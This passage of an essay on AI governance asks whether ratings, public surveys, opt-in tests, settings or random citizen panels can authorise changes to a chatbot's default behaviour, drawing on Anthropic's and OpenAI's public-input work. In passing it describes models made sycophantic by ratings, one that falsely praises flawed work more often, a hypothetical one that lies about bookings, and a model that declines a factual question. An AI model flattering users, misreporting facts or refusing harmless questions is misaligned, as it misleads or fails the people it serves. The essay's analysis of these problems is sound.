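About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and serving people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on math and language tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

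This was much closer to a collective decision than ratings are. The participants knew what their votes were for and answered a question about the model's general conduct, and the researchers trained a model on the result. But the participants voted on sentences without seeing how a model would behave if it followed them. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the friendliest response and also the most objective one. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts and had no direct way to measure how well it followed its principles. Someone who voted for both friendliness and objectivity has not decided what a chatbot should say about a bad business plan, and a change like the GPT-4o update affects such answers.

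### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI recruited people who could read English, about a third of them in the United States, and showed each person 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. Participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure partly reflects how the model interpreted the Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

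Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one accepted amendment, which clarifies that ChatGPT may write political material for a broad audience whatever the topic, candidate or party, as long as the material does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The reviewers declined to allow political content tailored to narrower audiences, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. They postponed a request to allow erotica for consenting adults, although a large share of participants supported it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what OpenAI accepted and declined.

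The reviewers had a reasonable case. Participants had judged each reply in isolation, so someone who approved of an erotic story had not been asked to consider how to keep it from children. But OpenAI should then have asked participants a more complete question. Instead, it used the survey as advice and did not check with participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

The participants' answer did little to determine OpenAI's policy on erotica, which changed twice in seven months while the survey result stayed the same. In October 2025, less than two months after the postponement, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica. He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By the following March, the company was backing away from the feature after technical problems in testing and a turn towards business customers,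 according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

OpenAI has continued to consult the public since then. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the survey's participants had used to judge replies, which explain preferences in a way that a ranking alone would not. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. In a follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of whom were new, participants preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Hitzig and colleagues suggest using the scores to diagnose a model's behaviour and warn against using them as a training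 target.

OpenAI still decides what the Spec says. Anyone at the company may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Unlike a panel, an open invitation lets anyone contribute, but it brings back the problem of self-selection.

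### Testing an update on volunteers who know about it

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could comment on a model before launch. If volunteers knew what had changed and could go back to the old version, the test could meet the conditions for individual consent that ordinary ratings do not meet.

A new model may influence the people judging it, so a developer could ask volunteers whether they approve of the change at three points: after reading a description of it, after a few weeks of use, and after going back to the old version for a while. Suppose 40 per cent approve at first, 70 per cent after using the model and 45 per cent after the break. Most of the gain then depended on regular use of the model, and the developer should be wary of citing the 70 per cent. If approval stayed at 70 per cent after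 the break, the volunteers would more plausibly have learned something about what they like.

Volunteers are usually keener on new technology than other people, so a developer cannot treat their approval as everyone's. The developer could reduce this bias by inviting users at random, but those who accept would still differ from those who ignore the invitation. Volunteers also cannot agree on anyone else's behalf.

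### Settings that leave other users alone

If each user can have the manner they prefer, a developer may not need a collective decision. OpenAI's Model Spec divides its rules into hard limits, which no user can remove, and defaults, which apply until a user or business customer asks for something else. ChatGPT can infer a preferred tone from the conversation, but it should become less truthful or objective only if someone explicitly tells it to, because OpenAI thinks these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

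Under that rule, a user who wants ChatGPT to be less objective with her has to say so in words. But if the company trains on thumbs-up ratings that reward agreement, the model may become less objective with everyone, although no user asked for that. It would be odd to require an explicit instruction for a change that affects one user but accept unexplained ratings as authorization for a change that affects all of them.

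Settings work for tone, length and format, and for role-play that an adult knows to be fiction. Several kinds of change lie beyond them.

A user setting cannot determine what users may do to other people through the model. If the request for tailored political content were made a setting, a campaigner who switched it on would be choosing for the voters who received the messages.

Settings also fail when users can't tell that anything is wrong. Few people will look for a setting that prevents false reports of bookings, and they shouldn't have to.

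A default applies to people who never open the settings menu, and OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful". A setting usually adds an instruction to a model everyone shares, without removing what the model learned in training. If an update has made the model worse at noticing flaws in business plans, a user who selects a blunt personality may get a blunt reply that still misses the flaws.

For these changes a developer must either decide alone and answer for the decision, or find a group that can decide for others.

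### The dispute over democratic control

People disagree about whether the public should make such decisions. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Baum consider two kinds of reason for letting the people affected by AI determine its values, instead of leaving this to ethics experts. One is that the results would be better, and the other is that public decisions prevent a few people from illegitimately imposing their values on everyone else. Experts disagree about morality, and even about how to settle moral questions, so they cannot simply prove to everyone else that a model has the right values. A democratic decision is meant to provide a political justification where such proof is unavailable.

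Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about how far this works. They think it would be particularly difficult to show that democratic procedures would prevent illegitimate coercion, and they suggest combining expert judgement and public participation with safeguards against monopoly. Those safeguards matter for chatbots because a user who loses a vote can switch to a competitor only if one behaves differently. If every company adopted the same majority's preferences, that user would have no alternative.

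In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov are more pessimistic about current methods. They ask what reason a person who reasonably disagrees with a model's answer to a controversial moral question has to accept it. The reason might be epistemic (the method tends to produce correct answers) or political (the method was a fair way to settle the matter). They argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI provide neither kind of reason.

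Their challenge applies to Anthropic's trial as well as to thumbs-ups. A thousand people who vote on one-line principles have no special insight into ethics, and an outvoted user in Kenya has no obvious reason to defer to a sample of Americans. A panel could better answer the political part of the challenge if it represented the people the model affects and gave the losing side a fair hearing. Coyne adds that majority decisions have a stronger claim on the losers when there are many votes on different issues, because people who lose one vote may win the next. A regular series of panels would give them that chance, unlike a single survey.

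In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Himmelreich opposes calls for wider participation in AI. He argues that they are poorly grounded because AI does not generally need the kind of legitimacy that democracy provides. He also argues that participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that create new injustices, leave unaddressed the moral problems that participants fail to notice, and do little about the injustices that prompted the calls. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

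Much of this argument is persuasive. Legislatures and courts already deal with fraud, defective products and the protection of children, and they have powers that a company's panel could not match. Few people have time to vote on every chatbot's tone. But governments are unlikely to decide how gently a model should criticize a short story, and many people would not want them to. Someone still has to decide, and at present the developer does.

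Himmelreich's first objection also helps show what is at stake in the argument from ratings. A company may not need a vote to change its own product, but it needs a democratic procedure if it wants to say that users made the decision.

### Whether panels are too small, too slow or too tame

On a yes-or-no question, a random panel of 1,000 people can usually identify the majority view among hundreds of millions of users, but it becomes less reliable as opinion becomes more evenly split. If 60 per cent of a population favours a change, a random panel of 100 will fail to produce a majority for it only about 3 per cent of the time. If 52 per cent favours it, a panel of 1,000 will fail about one time in nine. An organizer can deal with close questions by requiring more than a bare majority and leaving the model's values unchanged when the panel falls short.

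Small groups are harder to represent. A community that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have about 20 members on a panel of 1,000, so an estimate of its opinion could easily be off by 22 percentage points. Organizers can recruit extra people from such groups and report each group's answers separately. They can also use a scoring rule like the one in Anthropic's trial, if the group is large and distinct enough for the algorithm to detect.

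Voting on individual updates can be too slow. The prompts in OpenAI's survey drew on the February 2025 edition of the Spec, and the company published the results at the end of August, while Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Instead of approving each version, a panel could set limits that last for a year, for example on how often the default model may praise seriously flawed work. Engineers could then release any number of versions within those limits. Returning to an earlier version in an emergency would not need a vote, because people would already have accepted that version.

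The most serious of these objections is the suspicion that companies will get the panels they want. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey. The organizers of Anthropic's trial wrote the 21 statements it began with, seven of them directly inspired by the company's constitution, although Huang and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much. Both companies released their data, so outsiders can recount the votes and try other scoring rules, but the data don't show how participants would have answered questions they weren't asked.

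A developer could have an independent body draw the sample of panelists and word the question, and let the developer's critics help write the briefing. The developer would also have to publish in advance which answers it would follow. Companies may be reluctant to give up so much control, but a company that keeps the final say can't describe the outcome as the panel's decision.

### A warmer model, decided in three ways

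Suppose a developer wants to make its default model warmer. In internal tests, the new version comforts people in distress more skilfully. It also praises seriously flawed work in 12 out of 100 cases, up from 8.

The developer's first option is to rely on ratings alone. In an A/B test, the share of rated replies that get a thumbs-up rises from 60 to 66 per cent. This is good evidence that the raters enjoyed the warmer replies. It doesn't authorize the change, because the raters didn't know that a change was proposed or that it came with four extra cases of false praise in every hundred. The developer may still be entitled to release the model as its own product, but it would then itself have to justify the false praise.

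Suppose the developer invites 40,000 randomly chosen users to an announced test, and 10,000 accept. They read about the gain in comfort and the rise in false praise, see examples of both, and use each version for two weeks. Then 6,500 choose the warmer model and 3,500 choose the old one. The developer now has permission to give the warmer model to those 6,500 people for as long as they want it, but it has no permission from the 3,500, the 30,000 who did not accept the invitation or the millions who never received one. The obvious step is to offer the warmer version as an option and leave the default unchanged. The 6,500 have also consented only to the model's effects on themselves. If one of them asks about a quarrel with his sister, he cannot consent on her behalf, and she has an interest in his getting honest advice.

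The developer needs the third procedure to change the default. An independent body draws 1,000 people at random from the countries where the chatbot is available, including some who never use it. They read the same briefing, compare replies without knowing which version produced them, and hear from a widow whom a warm chatbot helped and a man who lost his savings on a plan that a warm chatbot had praised. After discussing the change, they vote on whether the default should become warmer if false praise stays at 8 per cent, and whether it should become warmer even if false praise rises to 12 per cent. The developer has promised to adopt any proposal that at least 55 per cent support, and to keep the old default otherwise.

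The panel supports the first proposal, with 64 per cent in favour, and rejects the second, with 41 per cent in favour. The margin of error is about 3 points, so neither result is in doubt. The developer now has the panel's authority to make the default warmer for everyone, including people who would have voted against it, though they can still choose a cooler tone in their settings. It can't release the version it built, because that version also adds extra praise. Its engineers must add the warmth without the praise, and if they can't, the old default stays.

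The vote also doesn't cover an even warmer model the next year, or a model that lies about bookings to keep people cheerful. No majority could approve those lies on behalf of the people deceived. The permission also depends on the figures in the briefing. If the engineers succeed in the laboratory but false praise rises to 15 per cent in public use, the developer is no longer running the model that the panel approved, however good its ratings are.
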